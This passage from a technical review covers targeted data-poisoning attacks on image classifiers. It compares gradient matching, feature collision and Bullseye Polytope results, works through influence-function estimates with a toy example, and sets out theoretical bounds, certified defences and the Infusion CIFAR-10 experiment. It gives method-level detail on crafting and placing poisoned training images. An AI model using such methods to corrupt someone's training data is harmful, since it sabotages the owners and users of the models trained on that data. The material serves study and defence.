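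If ε is unlimited, the best alteration is to replace the image with the car photograph, which produces the mislabelled copy that gradient matching imitates. A smaller ε limits how closely gradient matching can imitate that copy.

The gradient-matching objective is also related to Koh and Liang's estimate. If H⁻¹ in their formula is replaced by the identity matrix, and y by the target label, the attacker's goal becomes to increase g_p · g_i, where g_i is the training image's gradient. Gradient matching increases this product divided by the lengths of the two gradients. Zheng and Li calculate much the same quantity without second derivatives. They move the proxy a small step toward the target label and compare how the loss on each poisoned image responds to its colour values before and after the step. On CIFAR-10, their attack succeeded in 97.8% of grey-box trials and over 80% of black-box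 trials. Unlike feature collision and polytope attacks, it can also use images that do not have the target label.

Geiping and colleagues compared four methods on networks trained from scratch. They changed 1% of CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over ten probes, training eight models for each.

| Method | Six-layer network, ε = 32/255 | ResNet-18, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.3% | 90.0% |
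| Bullseye objective | 78.8% | 3.8% |
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.3% |
| *MetaPoison* | 35.0% (at ε = 16/255) | 42.5% |

The feature-based methods did much better on the shallow network, where ε was also twice as large. Poison transferred better to some networks than to others. At ε = 8/255, poison designed on a ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials against ResNet-18 networks, 36% against MobileNet-V2 and 8% against VGG11. Designing the poison on six proxy networks, two of each type, raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

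### ImageNet and Google Cloud AutoML

Gradient matching needs only the poisoned images and one trained proxy, so an attacker can use it on ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes) without training an ImageNet model. Geiping and colleagues made the poison in under four GPU hours and estimated that *MetaPoison* would have needed more than 500 GPU days. With 0.05% of the images altered and ε = 8/255, the attack succeeded against a newly trained ResNet-18 80% of the time. They used ten probes and trained one model for each, so this presumably means eight successes out of ten.

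The poisoning budget is a percentage of the whole training set, but the attack alters only images that already have the target label, so a small budget can cover much of that class. An average ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the dataset. To make a model classify an otter as a Labrador retriever, an attacker with a 0.1% budget would alter about as many images as the whole Labrador class contains, and one with a 0.05% budget would alter about half that many. On CIFAR-10, a 1% budget is 500 of the 5,000 images in the target class.

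The attack can succeed even if the victim collects only part of the poison. Geiping and colleagues removed a random half of the training data, clean and poisoned alike, and the attack still succeeded in all five runs. When they removed 70%, it succeeded in three of five.

The attack was also tested on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on uploaded data without revealing the model's design. The poison was designed on a ResNet-18, with a budget of 0.1% and ε = 32/255, which allows colour changes of up to about an eighth of the range. The service then trained five models on the poisoned data. The target label was among the top five predictions in all five runs and came first in one. Only a first-place prediction counted as success in the other experiments, so by that standard the attack succeeded in one run out of five, for a single probe. The poison clearly affected a system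 the attackers knew very little about, but it did not reliably determine the top prediction.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses these attacks, often to test defences. *SAGE* altered 500 CIFAR-10 images and ran 20 trials for each setting. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded at these rates.

| Attack | Victim's training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 22/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
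| Feature collision | Starts from a pretrained network known to the attacker | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Starts from a pretrained network known to the attacker | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 75% | 95% | 100% |

Feature collision falls far short of the 100% success rate in its original two-class test, even with 500 poisoned images instead of one. Gradient matching does better at 8/255 than the 45% Geiping and colleagues reported for the same type of network, though the two groups trained their victim networks differently. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in only 30% of trials against a network trained from scratch.

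Averages like these don't show the large differences between probes. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient matching with a 1% budget on 100 test pictures of aeroplanes, tried all nine wrong labels for each, and trained eight models per attack. The average success rate was 78.9%, but few attacks were close to it. About 59% succeeded every time, and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

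To predict which test pictures would resist the attack, each was scored by how often 100 clean models labelled it correctly, counting every epoch of every training run. The attack's success rate was 47% on the 50 highest-scoring aeroplane pictures and 94% on the 50 lowest-scoring ones. It was 22% on one car picture that the clean models almost always classified correctly.

The low-scoring group makes the attack look stronger than it is. One car in the group was classified correctly less than 3% of the time without any poison, so an attacker who changes its prediction is mostly replacing one error with another. The score also predicts the attack's success poorly outside the extremes. In a random sample of 200 aeroplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, and on Tiny ImageNet it did not predict success consistently.

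The same pattern appeared when the victim trained only a final layer on top of a pretrained network. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 95% of the low-scoring pictures and 50% of the high-scoring ones. Feature collision succeeded on 28% and 1%, although Xu and colleagues had kept only pictures that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training.

All these attackers knew the victim's type of network and could replace training images with altered versions. Xu and colleagues consider replacing images notably easier than only adding new ones.

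A larger budget helps less than one might expect. For dogs, an easy class to attack, cutting the budget from 1% to 0.1% lowered the attack's success rate from 96% to 26% on high-scoring pictures and from 99% to 66% on low-scoring ones. In a separate test on the ten highest-scoring pictures, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%.

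## Why a mislabelled copy usually moves the model further

Koh and Liang's estimate for an altered image also works when the attacker replaces the whole image and its label. One formula therefore covers both attacks and shows why the mislabelled copy usually moves the model further.

### One formula for both attacks

Suppose the attacker replaces example i in a training set of N examples, and the victim retrains the model. The log-probability of the target label for the probe changes by about

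(1/N) gᵀH⁻¹(g_new − g_i).

The three gradients all come from the model trained on clean data:

- g is the loss gradient for the probe with the target label, such as the car photograph labelled "ship".
- g_i is the loss gradient for the example the attacker removes.
- g_new is the loss gradient for the example that takes its place.

H is again the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, also called the curvature matrix. The raised T turns g from a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number.

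As in the estimate for an altered image, multiplying the change in the parameters by g gives the change in the probe's loss under the target label. That loss is the negative log-probability of that label, so reversing the sign gives the formula.

For a mislabelled copy, g_new equals g, so the copy contributes (1/N) gᵀH⁻¹g. When the average training loss curves upward in every direction, H is *positive definite*, and so is its inverse. vᵀH⁻¹v is then positive for every nonzero v, so the copy's contribution cannot be negative.

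If the attacker instead keeps the label and changes the input by a small δ, then

g_new − g_i ≈ Bδ,

where B is the mixed derivative ∇x∇θL(x_i, y_i), the gradient's response to changes in the colour values. The gain is now (1/N) gᵀH⁻¹Bδ. If no colour value may move by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving each one the full distance in whichever direction helps. The gain is then ε/N times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in gᵀH⁻¹B. Halving ε halves it.

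Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, derive the best direction for δ when its overall size is limited, and note that changing the input may not be able to produce the desired parameter movement. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and a typical network has millions of parameters, so small changes to one image can move the parameters in only a few of the possible directions, whereas a mislabelled copy supplies g itself.

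### A worked example

Logistic regression with two input numbers is simple enough to work through by hand. The model gives label 1 the probability σ(θ·x), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and θ·x is the sum of each weight times its input. For an example with label y, the loss gradient is (σ(θ·x) − y)x, a standard result that Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) use in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*.

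Let the weights be (−2, 0), the probe (1, 0) and the target label 1. The attacker can replace or alter one training example, (0.2, 1), which has the label 1. To keep the arithmetic short, we take H to be the identity matrix and omit the factor 1/N.

For the probe, θ·x is −2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = −2, and σ(−2) is 0.1192. The gradient g is therefore (0.1192 − 1) × (1, 0) = (−0.8808, 0). The table gives the same steps for the other inputs, with small differences in the last digit due to rounding.

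| Example, with label 1 | θ·x | σ(θ·x) | Gradient | Product with g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled copy (1, 0) | −2 | 0.1192 | (−0.8808, 0) | 0.7758 |
| Original example (0.2, 1) | −0.4 | 0.4013 | (−0.1197, −0.5987) | 0.1055 |
| Altered example (0.3, 1) | −0.6 | 0.3543 | (−0.1937, −0.6457) | 0.1706 |

Replacing the original with the copy gains 0.7758 − 0.1055, or about 0.67. Moving the original's first coordinate by 0.1 gains 0.1706 − 0.1055, or about 0.065, which is about a tenth as much. Moving the second coordinate as well would add nothing, because its weight and the second entry of g are both zero. The most the attacker can gain with ε = 0.1 is therefore about 0.065.

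The mixed derivative gives nearly the same answer. As the first coordinate rises, the first entry of the gradient changes at the rate

σ(1 − σ) × θ₁ × x₁ + (σ − 1) = 0.2403 × (−2) × 0.2 − 0.5987 = −0.6948.

Multiplying by the change of 0.1 and by −0.8808 gives 0.061. The small gap between this and 0.065 comes from treating the gradient as a straight line.

The factor of ten depends on the numbers chosen, but the gap has two general causes. First, the copy is much farther from the original than the altered example is, differing by 0.8 in one coordinate and 1 in the other. Second, the copy has a higher loss. Each gradient here contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's own label. That factor is 0.88 for the copy and 0.60 for the original. A well-trained network gives most training examples' labels a probability near 1, so those examples have tiny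 gradients. The mixed derivative contains the same factor, so altering such examples slightly has little effect.

### Adding the copy and removing the original

The 0.67 is the 0.7758 gained by adding the copy minus the 0.1055 lost by removing the original, which was already pushing the model toward label 1 for the probe. An attacker who adds the copy and leaves the original in place gets the full 0.7758.

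Removing the original can also help the attacker. If the original had the label 0, its gradient would be 0.4013 × (0.2, 1) = (0.0803, 0.4013), and its product with g would be −0.0707. Replacing it with the copy would gain 0.7758 + 0.0707, or about 0.85. An attacker who can choose which examples to replace should therefore choose ones that push the model away from the target label.

The guarantee that the contribution cannot be negative applies only to the added copy. The example (2, 1), which has label 1, has a product with g of 1.7299, so replacing it with the copy would lower the log-probability of the target label by about 0.95.

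When a slightly altered example replaces the original, most of the added term cancels against the removed one because the two examples have nearly the same gradient. Some attackers can add altered examples but cannot remove the originals. In the worked example, such an attacker would gain 0.1706 by adding the altered example, but would already gain 0.1055 by adding an exact duplicate of the original. An experiment that inserts altered images therefore needs a control with unaltered duplicates. Otherwise, researchers will attribute to the alteration an effect that mostly comes from the extra example.

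### Where the calculation fails

The copy's gain is guaranteed only if H is positive definite, and a neural network's H usually isn't. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports a curvature of about −5 in one direction of a ResNet. If g points mostly in such a direction, gᵀH⁻¹g is negative, and the formula gives the absurd result that training on the car labelled "ship" makes "ship" less likely. The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. Rosser and colleagues use a damped approximation of H that has no negative curvature, so the copy's term is positive by construction.

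Lyu, Jang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* that damping biases the estimate. But without damping, directions with little curvature can dominate the estimate, because H⁻¹ multiplies a direction with a curvature of 0.001 by 1,000.

The formula also assumes that the parameters move only a little, and replacing many examples moves them a long way. Lyu and colleagues prove an error bound for estimates of this kind that grows with the square of the estimated movement. A hundred copies make that movement about 100 times as large as one copy does, so the bound grows about 10,000-fold. The change to the picture can be large, because shifting weight from one example to another works for any new input or label, as Koh and Liang explain. Only the step with the mixed derivative needs a small δ.

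Repeated copies also bring diminishing returns, which a first-order formula cannot show. Heo and colleagues add a second-order term for groups of examples. For r identical copies, their estimate of the gain has the form

r·a − r²·b,

where a is the first-order gain from one copy and b depends on the curvature of the probe's own loss. When b is positive, each copy adds less than the one before. For large r the expression even falls, which is an artefact, but the levelling-off is real. In the worked example, the log-probability of the target label starts at log 0.1192, or −2.13, and cannot rise above 0, so no number of copies can add more than 2.13.

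Images altered to push the model in a common direction reach the same limit, though it takes more of them. The mislabelled copy's advantage per example should therefore shrink when both attackers use many examples.

Long retraining is the hardest problem to fix. Schioppa and colleagues prove that, even without convexity, a slightly changed loss has a stationary point near the old one if H is invertible, but retraining is not guaranteed to reach it. When they gave 16 training examples slightly more weight and continued training, the parameters diverged exponentially from those of the original run, both for a ResNet and for the language model BERT. They kept the batch order the same, so the change in weight alone caused the divergence.

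### How well the estimates match retraining

For convex models, the estimates are very accurate. When Koh and Liang removed single examples from the training data of a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

Early work on predicting the effect of removing groups of examples gave mixed results. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that predicted and actual effects correlated well across many datasets, even where the predicted sizes were far off, but showed that this correlation need not hold in general. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) found that a second-order correction improved predictions for linear models. In deep networks, the predictions did not correlate significantly with the true effects, with or without the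 correction.

More recent studies show that the accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on how it treats the training run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through every training step instead of using H at the end. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also follows the steps but approximates them, and finds that the error grows with the learning rate and the amount of training remaining. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applies the *MAGIC* method to language models learning arithmetic. The table gives rank correlations between estimated and actual effects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

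| Study | Model and estimate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, earlier estimates | 0.25 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, exact derivative through training | 0.96 |
| Deng and colleagues | Small image network, learning rate 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Deng and colleagues | Small image network, learning rate 0.00001 | 0.79 |
| Lee and colleagues | Language model with 152 million parameters, 100 training steps | 0.86 to 0.99 |
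| Lee and colleagues | Language model with 86 million parameters, full training run | 0.17 to 0.22 |

The high figures come from conditions that favour the estimate. Ilyas and Engstrom held the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, which an outside attacker normally cannot know. Influence scores depend heavily on these details. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) swapped the positions of two training examples in a small digit classifier, which sharply changed the influence score of one of them. Lee and colleagues found that rankings of individual blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 between runs with different random seeds.

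The worked example used an even cruder estimate, setting H to the identity, which leaves a plain product of gradients. When Lee and colleagues tested that product at a single point in training, its correlation with the results of retraining was near zero. Koh and Liang give one reason from their digit classifier, where every colour value is zero or more. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the same label as the test image therefore appears helpful, although many are harmful. The example explains how the formula works, but its numbers don't predict what would happen in a real network.

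A high score also does not show why an example matters. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. The training examples that the estimates ranked highest were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact.

Nearly all this evidence concerns removing examples or changing their weight, whereas a clean-label attacker alters inputs. Wu and colleagues tested altered inputs when they tried to make a ResNet-18 forget some of its CIFAR-10 training images. They altered images in the direction given by the mixed derivative and updated the model on them. The updated model was meant to resemble one retrained without the forgotten images, but the method failed this test in all three runs. The best alterations either had too little effect to matter or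 substantially damaged the model. Making a model forget random images is a different goal from making it misclassify one probe, so the failure does not rule out poisoning, but it shows that a direction can be correct to first order and still not produce the intended model.

Poor influence estimates are a bigger problem for the clean-label attacker, because a mislabelled copy needs no estimate. Rosser and colleagues found that their altered images generally had less effect the longer they retrained the model. But gradient matching often works on networks trained from scratch, so poor influence estimates do not mean that every clean-label attack is weak.

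### What could reverse the order

A large enough ε removes the copy's advantage. In the worked example, moving the first coordinate of the training example from 0.2 to 1 gains as much as replacing the example with the copy. Moving it to 2 gains 1.62, more than twice as much, because the gradient is larger for an input further out in the same direction. The copy is therefore not the strongest possible single example, though an attacker who can insert anything could also insert the stronger one.

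A bound that is small in colour values may also allow a large change in the features that the final layer receives. When Koh and Liang altered training images for their dog-and-fish classifier, the colour values moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In the features, the movement was about as large as the corresponding average distance. The two coordinates in the worked example correspond to such features, so an invisible alteration can act like a move of 0.8 instead of 0.1.

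Many small changes can also have more effect than one large change. If the training data contain eleven examples like (0.2, 1), moving each by 0.1 gains about 0.72 in total, slightly more than replacing one example with a mislabelled copy. But eleven copies would gain about 7.4 by the same first-order sum, ignoring the factor 1/N and any diminishing returns. Rosser and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where 100 altered images did better than one copy but generally worse than 100 copies.

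## What has been proved about each attacker

The influence formula estimates what one attack does to one model. Learning theorists study a more general problem, in which they fix what the attacker may change and look for the learner that resists best. They measure the share of test inputs that the attacker could get misclassified by poisoning the training data separately for each input. Most of their results assume two labels, positive and negative, and a fixed set of rules for assigning them.

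### An attacker who can change anything

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who sees the probe and may replace a fraction η of the training examples with anything. The learner does not know which input is the probe. The paper proves that if some rule in the set classifies everything correctly, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is proportional to η times the VC dimension of the set.

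The *VC dimension*, d, measures how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. In one such set, each rule labels one interval of the number line positive and everything else negative. These rules can label two points in every possible way, but with three points, none can label the outer two positive and the middle one negative, so d is 2. For straight lines that divide a plane, d is 3.

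A flexible set of rules helps the attacker because the learner can infer little about the probe's label from the labels of other points. The proof uses d points that the rules can label in any way. One point is very common, and each of the others makes up η/2 of the data on average. If the probe is one of the rare points, at least half the time the attacker is allowed to relabel every training copy of it, and the learner can then only guess. This attack changes only labels, so the same lower bound applies to an attacker who can only flip them. Like adding a mislabelled copy, the attack gives the probe the wrong label, but it relabels copies already in the training data.

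A voting defence gives the upper limit on the error. The learner splits N training examples into about 7ηN groups, trains a rule on each, and follows the majority. The attacker can change at most ηN examples, so can affect only about a seventh of the groups. To win the vote, they also need many untouched groups to be wrong about the probe. Each group contains about 1/(7η) examples, which is enough to keep its rule's error below 7ηd. Allowing for the vote multiplies this bound by six, so the learner's error is at most 42ηd.

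The lower limit is ηd/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller. With η = 0.1% and d = 10, the lower limit is 0.03% and the upper limit is 42%, so the theorem shows how the error grows but gives little idea of its size. For a neural network with millions of parameters, the upper limit is normally far above 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) shows that the victim's error can still fall toward zero as the dataset grows, provided the number of changes the attacker makes grows more slowly, for example as √N for N training examples. If the attacker controls a constant share of the data, the error may never approach zero. In the paper's tests on real data, accurate models such as convolutional networks were more vulnerable than simpler ones, possibly because they fit individual training examples more closely.

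### When no rule fits perfectly

Labels are often noisy, and then even the best rule makes some errors. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that the attacker can then add about √(ηd) to the best rule's error, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, if ηd = 0.01, the attacker can cause an error of 1% when a perfect rule exists, and can add 10 percentage points to the best rule's error when none does.

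A coin example illustrates the attack. The learner sees a record of N past tosses and has to predict the next one. The attacker knows how that toss will land and may change a share η of the record. Suppose the coin is fair, N is 10,000, and the learner predicts heads whenever the record shows more than 5,000 heads. The number of heads will almost always be within 200 of 5,000, so an attacker who can change 200 tosses (2%) can push it to whichever side gives the wrong prediction. The learner is then wrong nearly every time, while guessing would be right half the time.

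Any learner that always gives the same answer for the same record has this weakness, unless it ignores the record. As the share of heads rises, its prediction must switch from tails to heads at some point, and the attacker can exploit that switch.

A learner can avoid this by picking 50 tosses at random and following their majority. On average, only one of the 50 is altered, while the winning side usually leads by several tosses, so the attacker rarely changes the result.

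An attacker who knew which 50 tosses the learner would pick could alter exactly those. Chornomaz and colleagues also show how to prevent this. The learner calculates the probability p that the sampling method would predict heads, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and predicts heads if the number is below p. Even an attacker who knows the number in advance can change the prediction only by moving p across it.

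### An attacker who must label everything correctly

In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) study an attacker who may add any number of examples but must label them all correctly. This attacker sees the probe and the training data but cannot change or remove anything. The attacker could add the car photograph only with the label "car", which would help the victim.

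Correct labels can still mislead a learner. In another example with the interval rules, every point between 0 and 1 is negative, and the training data are the points 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, all labelled negative. A learner that predicts positive on the longest interval containing no negative example chooses the gap between 0.4 and 0.9, and is wrong about every point in it.

To make the learner classify 0.2 as positive, the attacker adds two negative examples, at 0.57 and 0.73, which split the long gap into three pieces no longer than 0.17. The longest gap now runs from 0.1 to 0.3, so the attack succeeds even though every label is correct. With thousands of training examples, the gaps would be tiny and so would the learner's overall error. But the attacker could still choose which gap the error falls in, so every point outside the training data would be vulnerable.

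A more cautious learner predicts the shortest interval that contains all the positive examples, or no interval if there are none. Extra examples with correct labels can only extend this interval toward the true one, so they never make a correct prediction wrong. Both learners fit the training data perfectly, but only the first is vulnerable to this attacker.

Blum and colleagues prove that no learner is safe for some sets of rules, including linear classifiers in two or more dimensions. Their three-dimensional example uses points on a sphere, where a linear rule marks off a round cap. The original training data all lie on the edge of the cap and are positive. The attacker draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at the probe, then adds as many correctly labelled negative examples from it as there were examples in the original data. The training data now lie on two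 circles with opposite labels that meet at the probe. Nothing in the data shows which circle is the original, so the learner misclassifies the probe half the time.

If a clear gap separates the classes, learning becomes possible, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For support vector machines, this is true even if the attacker adds only one example.

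Blum and colleagues also consider an attacker who can add at most t examples. A learner can keep the vulnerable share of inputs to about dt/N, ignoring a logarithmic factor, and for some sets of rules no learner can do much better. Since t/N is roughly the attacker's share of the data, this is nearly the same rate as ηd. The defence is again a vote, and it works whether or not the added labels are correct. Requiring correct labels therefore doesn't make the learner's task much easier in the worst case, though it can help in particular cases, such as the cautious interval learner.

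The attacker in these proofs can add a genuine example wherever it is most useful, such as at 0.57, while an attacker limited by ε can only alter existing pictures slightly. The proofs therefore do not show that slightly altered pictures are as powerful as mislabelled copies. The 42ηd limit still holds against the ε-limited attacker, because altering a picture is one way of replacing it. The proofs that an attack must succeed do not apply, because they may need examples that this attacker cannot make.

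### Certificates and Deep Partition Aggregation

The results so far describe fractions of test inputs. A *certificate* applies to a single prediction and guarantees that it will stay the same under a stated number of changes to the training data, but not that it is correct.

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) describe a way to produce certificates. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of k subsets. For images, the formula sums the colour values and takes the remainder after dividing by k. They train a separate model on each subset, and the models vote on every test image. They fix the order of the data and the random seeds so an unchanged subset always produces the same model.

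Adding or removing one example changes only one subset, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose that 36 of 50 models classify the probe as a car, ten as a ship and four as something else. A vote that moves from "car" to "ship" narrows the lead of 26 by two, which is the most one change can do, so 13 changes could tie the two classes at 23 votes each. Ties go to the class that comes earlier in a fixed list. In CIFAR-10 "car" comes before "ship", so the prediction is certified against 13 added or removed examples.

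Levine and Feizi made a second version to defend against attackers who can only flip labels. These attackers cannot change the images, so every model can use features learned from all the images without using labels. Each model takes labels only from its own subset, and relabelling an image does not move it to another subset, so one flip again affects at most one vote.

The table shows results for German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits). The fourth column gives the number of changes at which half the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

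| Training data | Attacker's changes | Models voting | Changes certified for half the test images | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (39,209 images) | Insertions or removals | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| Traffic signs | Label flips | 50 | 25 | 97.1% |
| Traffic signs | Label flips | 400 | 176 | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | Insertions or removals | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |
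| MNIST (60,000 images) | Insertions or removals | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| MNIST | Label flips | 3,000 | 645 | 93.9% |

Most of the gap between the 176 label flips and the 20 arbitrary changes certified on traffic signs comes from the number of models, so it does not show that label flipping is nine times weaker as an attack. A vote among k models can never certify more than k/2 changes. With 50 models each, the two defences certify 25 flips and 20 arbitrary changes. The label-flip defence can use 400 models because each one starts with features learned from the whole dataset. Without those features, each of the 400 would have to learn 43 kinds of sign from about 100 pictures. The general defence's accuracy had already fallen to 56% with only 100 models.

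The figures are also guarantees about a defence, not measurements of what attackers can do. A certificate of 20 rules out every attack with 20 changes, but it does not show that any attack with 21 would work. It does not apply to an ordinary model trained on all the data at once, such as the dog-and-fish classifier that Shafahi and colleagues fooled with a single image.

The certificate for arbitrary changes covers mislabelled copies of the probe, because the attacker inserts a new input along with its label. The label-flip certificate assumes that the images are unchanged, so it does not cover these copies. Identical copies are a weak attack on this defence because the formula sends them all to the same subset, where a hundred of them can change only one vote. To reach more models, the attacker would have to make each copy slightly different.

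The arbitrary certificate also covers slightly altered pictures with unchanged labels. Each one counts as two changes, because the original leaves one subset and the new version may enter another. A certificate of 20 therefore covers 20 inserted copies but only ten altered pictures, whatever the size of the alterations. This count doesn't measure how much harm either kind of poison would do. Levine and Feizi also mention a certificate designed for small alterations, but on 13,007 images of digits it covered changes equivalent to at most two pixels in total across all the images.

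### Exact certificates against label flips

Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that a single change is enough to alter any model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many label flips it would take to alter each model's vote, then finds the combination of votes that would change the result with the fewest flips in total.

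The calculation is practical because training an extremely wide neural network is equivalent to using a simpler model. With two classes and strong enough regularisation (a penalty that limits how closely the model fits its training data), the prediction depends only on the sign of a weighted sum of the training labels. Each label counts as +1 or −1, and its weight reflects how similar its image is to the probe. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term, so the attacker does best by flipping the labels that most support the current prediction. If the sum is 9 and its largest terms are 3 and 2, the first flip lowers it to 3 and the second to −1, so changing the prediction takes two flips.

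On CIFAR-10, a vote among ten models of this general type withstood a median of 219 label flips, compared with 173 for a vote among 1,000. Splitting the data into many subsets can therefore lose robustness that the models themselves have. Levine and Feizi's figure of 392 is higher, but it comes from differently trained models. A single model trained on all the data still had some certified predictions at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

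An exact certificate for a single model gives the number of label flips a prediction can withstand. It also shows how strong the best attack is, because one more well-chosen flip would change the prediction. The certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the approximation for real networks improves as they get wider. It assumes the attacker can change only labels, so it gives no corresponding figure for inserted copies or altered pictures.

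## The CIFAR-10 experiment that set one attack against the other

Rosser and colleagues ran both attacks against the same network and the same probes. Their clean-label method, Infusion, uses the influence formula to choose which training images to alter and to calculate the changes.

The study was published in February 2026 and revised in March, and the figures here come from the revision. A later version went to DATA-FM, an April 2026 workshop on data problems in large models. Its main CIFAR-10 results are the same, judging by the summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*.

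### One trial, step by step

Rosser and colleagues first trained a small ResNet on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs. Each trial then used one test image as the probe and one of the ten classes as the target label. The trial had four steps.

1. They estimated how much each training image affected the network's answer for the probe. The estimate relies on EK-FAC, an approximation that makes H manageable by treating each layer of the network separately.
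2. They picked the 100 images whose influence most opposed the target label. This is 0.2% of the training data.
3. They altered these images in 50 small steps, each calculated to make the target label more probable. The labels stayed the same.
4. They went back to the network as it stood after nine epochs and reran the tenth epoch with the altered images in place of the originals.

The result of a trial is the change in the probability that the network gives to the target label.

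Infusion can alter images of any class. If the probe is a car and the target label is "ship", many of the 100 images are probably cars that resemble the probe, because training on those images leads the network to predict "car".

The choice of images mattered a great deal. Rosser and colleagues also tried four other selections, which all worked less well: random images, the images with the most positive influence, those with the largest influence in either direction, and the last 100 in the training order.

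The attacker in these trials knows far more than an outsider normally would, because they calculate the changes on the victim's network. The victim then repeats only the last tenth of the network's training.

### Results of the 2,000 trials

The main experiment used 200 test images, 20 from each class, and paired each one with all ten labels. The target label became more probable in all 2,000 trials, by 23.2 percentage points on average. The gains varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points, which is larger than the average.

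Rosser and colleagues also report that the log-odds of the target label rose by 5.14 on average. The log-odds of a probability p are normally log(p/(1 − p)), so a rise of 5.14 multiplies the odds by about 170. A target label with a probability of 1% would rise to about 63%, but one at 0.01% would rise to only 1.7%. This helps explain how the attack could raise the target label's probability every time and still change only a minority of the answers.

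The target label was the network's top prediction in 10% of trials before the attack and in 37.4% afterwards. The design guarantees the initial 10%, because each image was paired with all ten labels and one of them had to be the network's top prediction already, however accurate the network was. Excluding those 200 of the 2,000 trials, the attack succeeded in 547 of 1,800, or 30.4%, which is the figure to compare with the success rates of other targeted attacks.

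Even the 547 may include a few trials that were not really attacks. If the network originally mistook a car for a truck, one of the nine remaining target labels for that image is "car", and a success with that label would correct the network's mistake. With a clean error rate of 20%, for example, this would apply to 40 of the 1,800 trials.

Rosser and colleagues report that the target label's probability rose by 25.8 points relative to the other classes, as evidence that the attack is specific to that label. This figure only restates the 23.2-point rise in the label's own probability. The ten probabilities always add up to 100%, so the other nine must fall by an average of 2.6 points, which makes the difference 25.8. Neither figure shows whether the network kept its predictions for other images.

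### Infusion against one copy and a hundred copies

Rosser and colleagues then compared Infusion with three other methods. They ran each method 50 times, on the same pairs of probe and target label.

| Method | What happens to the training data | Labels | Effect on the target label's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100 images receive random changes with the same maximum size as Infusion's | Unchanged | Close to zero, at most about 10 points |
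| One mislabelled copy | The probe replaces the single most influential image | Wrong | Much smaller than Infusion's |
| Infusion | 100 images receive calculated changes | Unchanged | Between those of one copy and 100 copies |
| 100 mislabelled copies | Copies of the probe replace all 100 images | Wrong | Generally the largest, though Infusion matched it in some trials |

The random-noise control shows that neither rerunning the last epoch nor disturbing 100 images is enough to produce Infusion's effect, which also depends on the direction of the changes.

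Rosser and colleagues treat the 100 copies as a topline, but in the abstract on the ICLR conference website they also write that Infusion "can be competitive with inserting the explicit poison samples". In the March abstract, they narrow the comparison to "a small number of explicit behavior examples".

Infusion clearly beat one mislabelled copy, although it changed 100 times as many training examples, so "competitive" understates that result. The word is too strong for the comparison with 100 copies, because Infusion usually did worse. The break-even point could be almost anywhere between one copy and 100. Testing 5, 10 or 50 copies would have made the March wording easier to judge.

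The trials in which Infusion matched the 100 copies may also make the two attacks look more alike than they are. Rosser and colleagues compare the attacks by how much they change the target label's probability, and a probability cannot exceed 100%. If both attacks raise it from 1% to nearly 100%, they tie, even if the copies would also have worked on a much more confident network. Log-odds would separate such cases better.

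Infusion was also the only clean-label attack in the comparison. Another method, such as gradient matching, might have come closer to the topline.

### Replacing an image also removes it

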